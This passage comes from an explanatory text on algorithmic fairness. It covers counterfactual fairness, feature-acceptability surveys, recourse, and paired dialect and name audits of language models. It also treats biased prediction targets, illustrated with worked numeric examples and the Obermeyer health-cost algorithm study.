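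They use this example to argue against calibration, and the last row shows that error rates would expose this bank. But a bank could have equal error rates and still decide on the same grounds. If half of each group lived in the South, the bank would refuse 44% of the applicants in each group who would have repaid, and those with good credit records could still complain that the bank never looked at their records. A bank could also judge white applicants by their payment history and minority applicants by their neighbourhood, and the error rates could match if the two sources predicted default equally well.

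The bank doesn't use race, so forbidding it to do so would change nothing. A rule can discriminate without mentioning race, as did the literacy tests that American officials used until the 1960s to keep Black citizens from voting. Forbidding every stand-in for race isn't practical either, because nearly every useful feature is at least partly related to race.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed asking whether a prediction would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. Let A be the group, X the other recorded features and U the background factors that nobody recorded. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every possible prediction y,

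P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow means "set to". Both sides describe the same person with the same background factors. The left side keeps her actual group, a, while the right side changes her group to a′ and adjusts everything that group membership affects.

Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. As a causal graph:

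group → liking for red cars ← aggressiveness → accidents

To put numbers on this, let liking for red be X = U + 3A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. Take a driver with A = 1 and X = 7. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the background factor from the record: U = 7 − 3 = 4.
2. Set A to 0.
3. Recalculate what depends on A: X = 4 + 0 = 4.

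An insurer that charges 100 + 20X would charge this driver 240, but only 180 if the driver belonged to the other group. The price is unfair even though the insurer doesn't use race to set it. To remove the effect of race, the insurer has to include race in the formula. If it charges 100 + 20(X − 3A), the price is 180 either way.

A perfect predictor can fail the test of counterfactual fairness. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away qualified people from one group, who then default on their loans because they have no work. A lender that foresaw every default would satisfy equalized odds, but some of the people it refused would have had a job and a loan if they had belonged to the other group. A predictor can also pass the test and be useless. If a college flags students by tossing a coin, its flags are counterfactually fair but predict nothing.

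The test applies to each person because averages can hide opposite effects. If changing everyone's group would turn 100 loan rejections into approvals and 100 approvals into rejections, the average effect would be zero. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a variant that measures the share of people whose prediction would change. All 200 applicants in this example would count toward that share.

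Kusner and colleagues tested their method on the records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance test scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex affect all three. One fair model estimated each student's underlying "knowledge" and predicted grades from that alone. Another used the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. The typical error was 0.873 for an ordinary model with every feature, 0.894 for an ordinary model without race and sex, and 0.929 and 0.918 for the two fair models. When they simulated students with a different race, the predictions of both ordinary models changed. This result depends on their causal model being right, because they used it to run the simulation.

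### Counterfactual fairness in schools

A simpler way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that the group does not influence. Kim and Kim, whose Open University results showed little further gain from this approach for disability, also tested it on final grades in two Portuguese secondary schools. An algorithm estimated the causal graphs from the data, and they then dropped every feature downstream of gender. The table gives the distance between the predictions for boys and girls, and the typical error of a linear model:

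| | Mathematics: distance | Mathematics: error | Portuguese: distance | Portuguese: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.73 | 2.03 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Without gender | 0.74 | 2.01 | 0.63 | 1.19 |
| Without gender and its effects | 0.12 | 4.17 | 0.10 | 2.82 |

Leaving out gender alone did not narrow the distance in mathematics. Leaving out its effects as well cut the distance by about 84% but doubled the error. The error grew because the model could no longer use a pupil's earlier marks, which, in the graph, gender affected through study time. Few teachers would consider it unfair to predict a pupil's next mark from earlier ones. Kusner and colleagues allow versions of the test that forbid only some causal paths, but somebody has to decide which paths are fair.

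The distances compare boys with girls, so they are closer to a measure of demographic parity than of what would happen to the same pupil if their gender were different. The graphs also rest on the assumption that all effects are linear, and the mathematics data covered only 395 pupils.

### Disputes about the counterfactual

The main objection is that nobody can check the causal model. Kusner and colleagues concede that even experiments on every variable could not identify the correct model, since infinitely many models fit the same data. The two lenders with identical statistics raised a similar problem, but an example in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) shows that this one is more fundamental.

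Suppose a college replaces each test score with the number of standard deviations the student is above or below her own group's average. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the new scores have the same distribution in each, so demographic parity holds. They are counterfactually fair only if a student two standard deviations above her group's average would also have been two above in the other group. If the correlation between students' actual scores and the scores they would have had in the other group is 0.5, she would on average have been only one above. Nobody observes the same student in both groups, so this correlation cannot be determined from data.

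Silva was replying to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022), which argued that any predictor that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and vice versa, perhaps after a trivial change. It also argued that two simple methods outperformed three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on several datasets. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest causal graphs, but shows that the reverse requires strong assumptions about the correlation. The practical advice is to treat a causal model as provisional and look for predictors that are close to fair under several competing models.

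Another objection is that "had this person been of another race" has no clear meaning, because it doesn't specify whether she would have had the same parents, grown up on the same street or gone to the same school. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that an analyst has to choose which imagined worlds count, and how close they must be to the real one, before the test can give a result. Kusner and colleagues reply that a change of race is shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which people can make. For instance, researchers can change the race an employer perceives by putting different names on the same job application. This reply works well for discrimination at the moment of decision, but less well for effects that build up over a lifetime.

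Critics have also argued that the test ignores what people overcome. If a law school applicant's disability halves her study time and she still gets the same marks as other applicants, she must be exceptional, but the critics say a counterfactually fair model would treat her as average. Silva shows that such a model can rate her higher. Suppose she scored 70 and would have scored 80 without the disability, while another applicant scored 70 and would have scored 60 with it. A model that averages each person's actual and counterfactual scores gives her 75 and the other applicant 65.

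Silva takes another worry more seriously. If her disability will also make law school harder, admitting her based on an imagined score may set her up to fail. He argues that institutions should share the burden of failure, for example by making it easy to transfer to another course. Institutions would have to adopt this as a policy, since prediction alone can't achieve it.

### Judging the features and the explanations

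Alternatively, an auditor can ask people which features are fair to use. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, define a model's process fairness as the share of people who consider every one of its features fair. If 80% accept attendance and 60% accept postcode, a model that uses both features has a process fairness between 40% and 60%, depending on how far the two sets of people overlap. Two further versions are based on whether people would accept a feature if it made predictions more accurate, or even if it made false alarms more common in one group.

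In a survey of 200 American online workers about the features in the COMPAS data, most accepted the use of the current charge and the number of earlier offences, fewer accepted the use of a juvenile record, and fewest accepted the use of sex and race. According to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of such surveys, people care most about whether a feature is relevant, reliable and a cause of the outcome. In a credit-rating study with 18 participants, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) found that people given suitable tools wrote their own rules to exclude some features or limit their importance.

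Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained a model on each of the 512 possible sets of features. Models with high process fairness also had small gaps in error rates between white and non-white defendants, but they were less accurate, mainly because many people objected to the use of age, a strong predictor. The gaps were small partly because these models used little information. A model with no features, for example, uses nothing that people could object to and makes the same prediction for everyone. The researchers also warn that the pattern may not hold where widely accepted features are closely related to race. Judgments of fairness also differed between people, and very conservative workers rated the features as fairer than very liberal workers did.

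Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that a list of inputs does not show how a model uses them. A model may receive race and hardly use it. They instead compare feature attributions, which divide a person's score among the features that produced it. Suppose two similar students, one from each group, both score 0.7 when the average is 0.3:

| Contribution to the score | Student in A | Student in B |
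|---|---|---|
| Attendance | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| Postcode | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| Total above average | +0.40 | +0.40 |

The scores and decisions are the same, but the reasons for them differ. The measure tests whether attributions have the same distribution among similar people in the two groups. Wang and colleagues used it on nine datasets to find the features responsible for a difference. Reducing the influence of those features also narrowed the gaps in outcomes and only slightly reduced accuracy.

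*Fairness and Explainability* (Zhao, Wang and Derr, 2022) compares the quality of the explanations that different groups receive. An explanation is good if hiding the feature it lists as most important makes the model much less accurate. One measure takes the best explanations overall and compares the share of each group that received one. The other compares the average quality of those explanations across groups. Knowing why a bank refused you is valuable, but neither measure tests whether the reason was fair. For example, a bank that refuses everyone from the South and says so would score well on explanation quality, even though its reason is unfair.

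Zhao and colleagues report that training a model to narrow the gap in explanation quality between groups also makes outcomes fairer, but their results are mixed. On German credit data, the gap in favourable predictions was 40 percentage points with an ordinary neural network and 7 with their method, but the gap in the share of good explanations rose from 4.5 to 10 points. That rise may be chance, because the results varied a lot between runs, but it is no evidence that the two goals are mutually reinforcing, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes them.

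All measures based on explanations depend on the explanations being faithful to the model. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers altered a model so that a sensitive feature appeared unimportant, although the model remained unfair. An institution could do the same to hide the reasons for its decisions.

### What a refused person can do

Recourse is a person's ability to change an unfavourable decision by changing something about themselves. Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least 600 points and makes errors at the same rates in groups A and B. Refused applicants in A have 590 points and those in B have 520. If each month of paying bills on time adds five points, people in A can qualify in two months, while people in B need 16. *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues, 2019) measures a group's recourse by the average distance between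 its refused members and the decision boundary, and proposes training models to make that distance equal across groups.

MADD would also reveal the gap in points, but points don't measure effort. If both groups had 590 points, and applicants in A could gain the ten they need by paying their bills while those in B could gain them only by moving, recourse would still be unequal. Actions also have side effects. A better-paid job, for example, raises income and, later, savings. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a causal model to measure the effort actions require, which again raises the dispute over whose model to use.

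Unequal recourse isn't always the lender's fault. If refused applicants in group B really are much more likely to default, making approval easier for them to reach could mean giving them loans they can't repay. Unequal recourse is the strongest evidence of unfairness when the obstacle to approval has little to do with repayment.

The tests in this section can disagree about the same institution. For the bank that scores everyone by neighbourhood, they give these answers:

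| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Fails if group membership affects where people live |
| Survey about features | Depends on how many people accept neighbourhood as a ground |
| Comparison of attributions | Passes, because similar people get the same reasons |
| Recourse | Fails if moving is harder for minority applicants |

Comparing attributions finds inconsistent reasons, but a bad reason applied consistently passes.

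### Changing only the name or the dialect

One version of the counterfactual is easy to test on language models. An auditor can give a model the same text twice, changing only a name or the dialect, and compare the answers. The auditor does not need a correct answer or a causal model of anyone's life, because the auditor controls what changes. But the test measures only the effect of the name or dialect in the text, and a name can suggest class or age as well as race.

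*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers gave the models texts in African American English, paired with versions in standard American English, and asked them to judge the writers. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. In hypothetical trials, they convicted 68.7% of these speakers, compared with 62.1% of standard American English speakers. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. The models described African Americans much more favourably when the prompt named them openly. Training on human feedback had made the open stereotypes milder without removing the hidden ones, so an audit that used only prompts naming race would have missed the problem.

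Later audits of hiring differ on who benefits. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off, these differences would change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

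*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) studied why some earlier tests had found no bias once the prompt told the model not to discriminate. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, with the models favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias, which is another reason not to rely on explanations. Finding no bias with a simple prompt is therefore weak evidence that a working hiring system is unbiased, and results for one model may not hold for its successors.

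A model can also be equally accurate across groups and still give them unequal advice. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues gave models different personas and set them a broad knowledge test. The differences in scores were negligible and mostly random. When the researchers asked for advice on salary negotiations, the answers showed pronounced bias that a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

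### When different answers are right

Some differences in how a model treats groups are appropriate, but a paired test counts every difference as suspect. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), by Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan and colleagues, gives the example of the American military draft, which applies to men but not to women, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong about one of them. The paper also argues that calling Muslims terrorists may do more harm than calling girls terrorists, so a model that assesses harm should not always rate the two statements equally.

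The researchers wrote 16,000 questions covering eight situations. Some have factual answers, such as who the draft covers, and others depend on values. They measured how often a model distinguishes between groups when it should, and how often it is right when it does. A model that never distinguishes between groups would pass every paired test but score zero on the first measure. Across ten models, they found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at distinguishing between groups when they should.

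Their approach lacks the main convenience of paired tests, because somebody has to decide when a difference is appropriate. For the draft, the law settles that. For a question about harm or historical disadvantage, people who disagree about fairness will also disagree about which answers are correct. An auditor of a hiring model can avoid much of this difficulty, because a name alone gives an employer no good reason to prefer one CV to an otherwise identical one.

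## When the target of prediction is itself biased

Auditors count a tool's errors by comparing its predictions with a recorded outcome, called the target. If the record is unfair to one group, equal error rates may mean only that the tool reproduces that record equally accurately for each group.

Suppose graders failed 50 students in group B who deserved to pass, but made no such mistakes in group A, and the college's tool flagged all 50. The college's records show 300 failing students in B, but only 250 of them deserved to fail. The tool flagged 280 students in B, and 120 of them deserved to pass: the 70 who passed and the 50 whom the graders wrongly failed.

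| | Group A | B, recorded results | B, deserved results |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10% | 70 of 700 (10%) | 120 of 750 (16%) |
| False negative rate | 30% | 90 of 300 (30%) | 90 of 250 (36%) |
| Precision | 75% | 75% | 57% |

Better predictions would not solve the problem, because even a tool that matched the record perfectly would flag all 50 wrongly failed students in B and no student in A who deserved to pass.

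A fairer tool could even look worse. A tool unaffected by the graders' mistakes might, in both groups, flag 10% of the students who deserve to pass and miss 30% of those who deserve to fail. It would flag only about 5 of the 50 wrongly failed students, and the college would count the other 45 as misses. B's recorded false negative rate would be 40%, compared with 30% in A, so an auditor who trusted the record would tell the college to flag more students in B. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found a similar problem in models that outline objects in images. When the labels for one group were corrupted, the measured gap between groups consistently differed from the true one, so closing the measured gap could increase the bias.

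### Three faults in a record

A record can be faulty because it measures the wrong thing. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their data show who was arrested, which also depends on where the police patrol. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a British welfare tool meant to find fraudulent claims. It predicted whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which includes honest mistakes. Such a substitute outcome is called a proxy, and it can be the wrong target even if officials record it perfectly.

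In the grading example, the college measures the right thing but records it differently for each group. *Disentangling Learning from Judgment* (2025) describes experiments in which teachers re-marked the same answers on ASSISTments, an online learning platform. Their marks often changed, and were slightly lower on average when the work was anonymous. This shows that marks depend on more than the answers, but the average drop doesn't identify which students, if any, the teachers had favoured.

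A model can learn a bias against one group only if its data reveal, directly or indirectly, who belongs to that group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested this with medical images by labelling 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. The mislabelling caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy when group membership was hard to detect from the images, but accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further the easier membership was to detect. Biased labels for one subgroup can also harm others that the model cannot easily tell apart from it. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast density, using one such subgroup's biased labels to set the threshold lowered the true positive rate by nearly 10 points in all of them, so comparing the subgroups would not have revealed the problem.

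The third fault is that some people are missing from the record. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have done so. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants in each group and lends to 500, of whom 400 repay. Among the refused applicants, 100 in A and 300 in B would have repaid, because loan officers turned away many good applicants in B. The bank then tests a new model:

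| Would-be repayers approved by the model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Among past borrowers | 360 of 400 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Among refused applicants | 90 of 100 (90%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Among all applicants | 450 of 500 (90%) | 420 of 700 (60%) |

The bank can see only the first row. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers using a second model to predict the missing outcomes. However, that model also has to learn from the people the bank accepted, who may differ from the rest in ways the bank never recorded.

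A record of every applicant can still leave out people who were discouraged from applying. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Fragility of Fairness* that women may not apply to a firm known for refusing them, so the firm can look fair when judged only on its applicants. They checked standard fairness datasets for three problems: outcomes measured by the wrong proxy, missing people, and outcomes shaped by the institution's own policies. An example of the third is a bank charging some borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

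### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

The best-known case of a wrong proxy comes from American health care, where health systems and insurers use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used example at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

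The hospital automatically nominated patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile. The algorithm did not use race. Its target was each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
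| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm was well calibrated for cost, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and more chronic conditions.

The two findings can both be true because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient cost $1,801 less a year on average. A model that predicted costs accurately therefore had to underestimate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty in getting to appointments, discrimination and lower trust in doctors.

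To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models that differed only in their targets, and compared the patients each put in its top 3%:

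| Target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of all chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the prediction target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

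Obermeyer and colleagues show that an audit can pass because it uses the wrong target. They tested calibration and did not report error rates by race, so their study is not an example of equalized odds hiding a bias, but an audit of error rates can pass for the same reason. The count of chronic conditions is also imperfect, because doctors can't diagnose people they never see. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap is larger than the one reported.

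The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Later research suggests that removing features can help even if the target stays the same. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the hospital data to train two models to predict costs, one with all 150 available features and one with only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. The smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, at every programme size. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial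 Biases* reports that the AEquity tool could identify the least biased target in the health-cost case from only 1,024 patients. Neither study collected data on new patients, so the manufacturer's analysis remains the stronger confirmation.

### Preserving or transforming bias

Obermeyer and colleagues could suggest a better target because the hospital's files contained one. Sometimes the outcome an institution wants to predict already reflects inequality. When the pandemic stopped England's A-level exams in 2020, the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to assign grades partly from each school's past results. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, describe how the results of earlier pupils capped the marks of strong students at historically weak schools. The algorithm was disproportionately likely to lower the grades of students from ethnic minorities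 and poorer families.

The algorithm would have seemed reliable if judged by how well it reproduced past results. After a public outcry, officials raised marks in line with teachers' predictions, but Wachter and colleagues note that this did not address the inequality that had held some schools back.

"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" divides fairness metrics into two kinds by how they treat existing bias. "Bias preserving" metrics take the inequalities in the record as given, and "bias transforming" metrics do not. Equalized odds is bias preserving because a tool that copies the record exactly will always satisfy it, though the same tool may fail demographic parity.

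Their legal argument concerns European Union law, and runs as follows:

1. EU non-discrimination law aims to achieve substantive equality, which means changing practices to "level the playing field" as well as preventing new discrimination.
2. A decision system that satisfies only a bias-preserving metric can carry old inequalities forward. This can create a prima facie case of indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage.
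3. Indirect discrimination is lawful only if it is justified, so an institution that chooses such a metric may have to justify the results.

They therefore recommend bias-transforming metrics for achieving substantive equality. Their argument does not imply that using equalized odds is illegal. A lender might be able to justify unequal approval rates by showing that it needs accurate estimates of repayment. But if someone showed that the repayment record resulted from discrimination, citing equal error rates would not be enough.

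### Why ignoring the target can also do harm

Demographic parity would not detect the biased grading at the college. The tool flags 280 students in each group, so it passes that test, and MADD, which compares scores without using outcomes, could be 0. But 30% of group A and only 25% of group B deserved to fail, and the graders hid this difference by making the groups look alike.

Enforcing demographic parity would have made matters worse in the health-care case. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected automatically. An auditor who compared only selection rates would have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. Equalizing the rates would have cut their share to 11.9%, but they needed a larger share because they were sicker, which the auditor could learn only from some measure of health.

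*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) raises the same objection about university admissions. One way to remove gender bias is to strip out everything in the applications that correlates with gender, which produces demographic parity. But if women are more likely to have worked in public service, and that experience is a real qualification for the course, this method denies them credit for it.

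*A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness* recommends demographic parity if analysts distrust the target, and equalized odds if they trust it and accept group differences that reflect it. Verger and colleagues distrust the target in education because hidden historical biases may have affected the data, and because the data omit much of what determines a student's success.

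The rule is a reasonable starting point, but we can distrust a target without knowing the true outcomes. Demographic parity corrects for the bias only if the groups would have had equal rates without it. If past injustice has made one group sicker, there is a strong case for giving it more than an equal share of care. The rule also treats trust as all or nothing, but the college may have good reason to trust most of its grades and doubt 50 of them.

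### Choosing a better target or better features

Replacing a bad proxy is the most direct remedy, but a good measure is often hard to find. No single number fully measures a person's health, and a firm can't observe how well the people it rejected would have done the job. If the target can't be replaced, the institution can still change which features the model uses.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain when leaving out a feature improves predictions. Suppose two people have equally long arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again because police there are more likely to notice an offence. But the same record probably reflects fewer offences, so that person may be less likely to commit another crime. Including the neighbourhood then improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime. The researchers prove that, for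 models in which the feature has a linear effect, omitting it improves predictions of the true outcome (here, crime) if, among otherwise similar people, the feature is related to the proxy (arrest) in one direction and to the true outcome in the other.

Researchers usually can't observe whether people in heavily policed areas commit more crimes than people elsewhere of the same age and with the same record. If their risk is sufficiently higher, leaving neighborhood out of the model makes its predictions worse. In a test on 25,918 people arrested for felonies, reoffending had to be simulated, and the better model depended on the assumptions used.

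Isley and colleagues choose features in advance. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores, from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then created a biased target by raising men's scores by b points on average and lowering women's by the same amount. A common type of model turns each application into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its text. Gender was not among the inputs, but the embeddings revealed it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. The model's preference for an application altered to look male over the same application altered to look female was approximately

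bias = baseline + 2b × 0.91

The baseline is the preference the model would have without biased scores. If b is 1, the target favours men by two points, and about 1.8 of those points carry over to the model's predictions.

One alternative is to have a language model score each application on hundreds of items that experts consider relevant, such as coursework and work experience. In one experiment, models trained on these items selected classes with smaller group disparities and better measures of quality. This works best if the bias is unrelated to the items, as it was in the experiment. If referees write weaker letters for women, a model that relies on ratings of those letters can still learn the bias.

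Coston's method tests whether a model is really predicting something it should not. It compares how well a model's scores predict acceptable outcomes, such as grades, with how well they predict something unacceptable, such as race. Coston tried it on a model that used test scores and earlier grades to predict law students' first-year results. The model passed for gender but not for race. Its predictions correlated more strongly with race (0.39) than with first-year grades (0.22), final grades (0.27) or passing the bar exam (0.29).

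Failing the test is officially inconclusive, and it calls for particular caution here because the test compares average prediction losses and 93% of the students were white. Under log loss, a common penalty for poor probability estimates, giving every student a 93% chance of being white produces an average loss of only 0.25, while giving every student a 50% chance of above-median grades produces an average loss of 0.69. A model could therefore seem to predict race better than grades while containing no information about race.

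### How wrong would the record have to be?

If an institution can't correct its target, an auditor can ask how much error would change the result. Suppose the college suspects that 50 of B's failing grades are wrong, but doesn't know which ones. If the tool flagged x of those students, B's true error rates are

FPR = (70 + x)/750

FNR = (40 + x)/250

As x goes from 0 to 50, the false positive rate rises from 9.3% to 16% and the false negative rate from 16% to 36%. The recorded rates are 10% and 30%, the same as for A, but the tool may make fewer errors of both kinds in B, or more. If we assume that, among students who deserved to pass, the graders' mistakes were unrelated to the tool's flags, x would be about 5 and the rates would be 10% and 18%. But that assumption is probably false if the tool learned from the same graders' past decisions.

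Fawkes and colleagues automated this kind of calculation, called sensitivity analysis, for many tests and types of bias. For a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on American census data, they allowed up to 5% of outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of people to be missing. Within those limits, the violation of equalized odds could be as large as the measure allows. This is a worst case, and most errors would do less damage. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with few assumptions and adding others one at a time, because an unrealistic assumption can create false confidence.

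Across 14 datasets, errors affected the demographic parity test the least and the predictive parity test the most. Demographic parity does not use the outcome, which explains much of its robustness. The result is therefore a reason to trust measurements of demographic parity, but not to think that equal selection rates are fair.

### Evidence from outside the record

To find out how wrong a record is, an auditor needs information from a source independent of whoever produced it. Blood tests provided this for the hospital. For policing, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that measured speeding from mobile-phone movements and found that some neighbourhoods received more tickets for the same amount of speeding. A bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Some would default, but the bank could then estimate how many of the people it had been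 refusing would have repaid.

The second source has to be independent of the model as well as of the original record. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, audited a model that outlines bones and discs in neck scans. They scored the same predictions for 76 scans twice, first against outlines reviewed by radiologists and then against outlines from another model trained on some of the same data:

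| | Expert outlines | Machine outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 100 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Gap between best and worst age groups | 2.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Significant differences, out of 63 tests | 0 | 11, all for age |

The machine outlines made the model look better than it was. They also made the age gap smaller but statistically significant, because the scores varied much less. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025), an earlier study of breast scans, called the problem of flawed reference labels a "biased ruler". Juni and colleagues say machine labels exaggerated the gap in that study. They advise auditors to use expert labels, say where the labels came from and report the size of a gap as well as its significance.

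Expert labels are not always fair, since the college's graders are experts too. The college could give new graders a random sample of papers from both groups, with names and original marks removed. If 50 of B's 300 failing grades are wrong, a sample of 60 failed papers from B should contain about 10 mistakes, while 60 from A should contain none. The college would also have to check papers that passed, in case graders were too generous to one group. Regrading can't show whether the exam itself was fair, or whether students in B failed because the college taught them badly.
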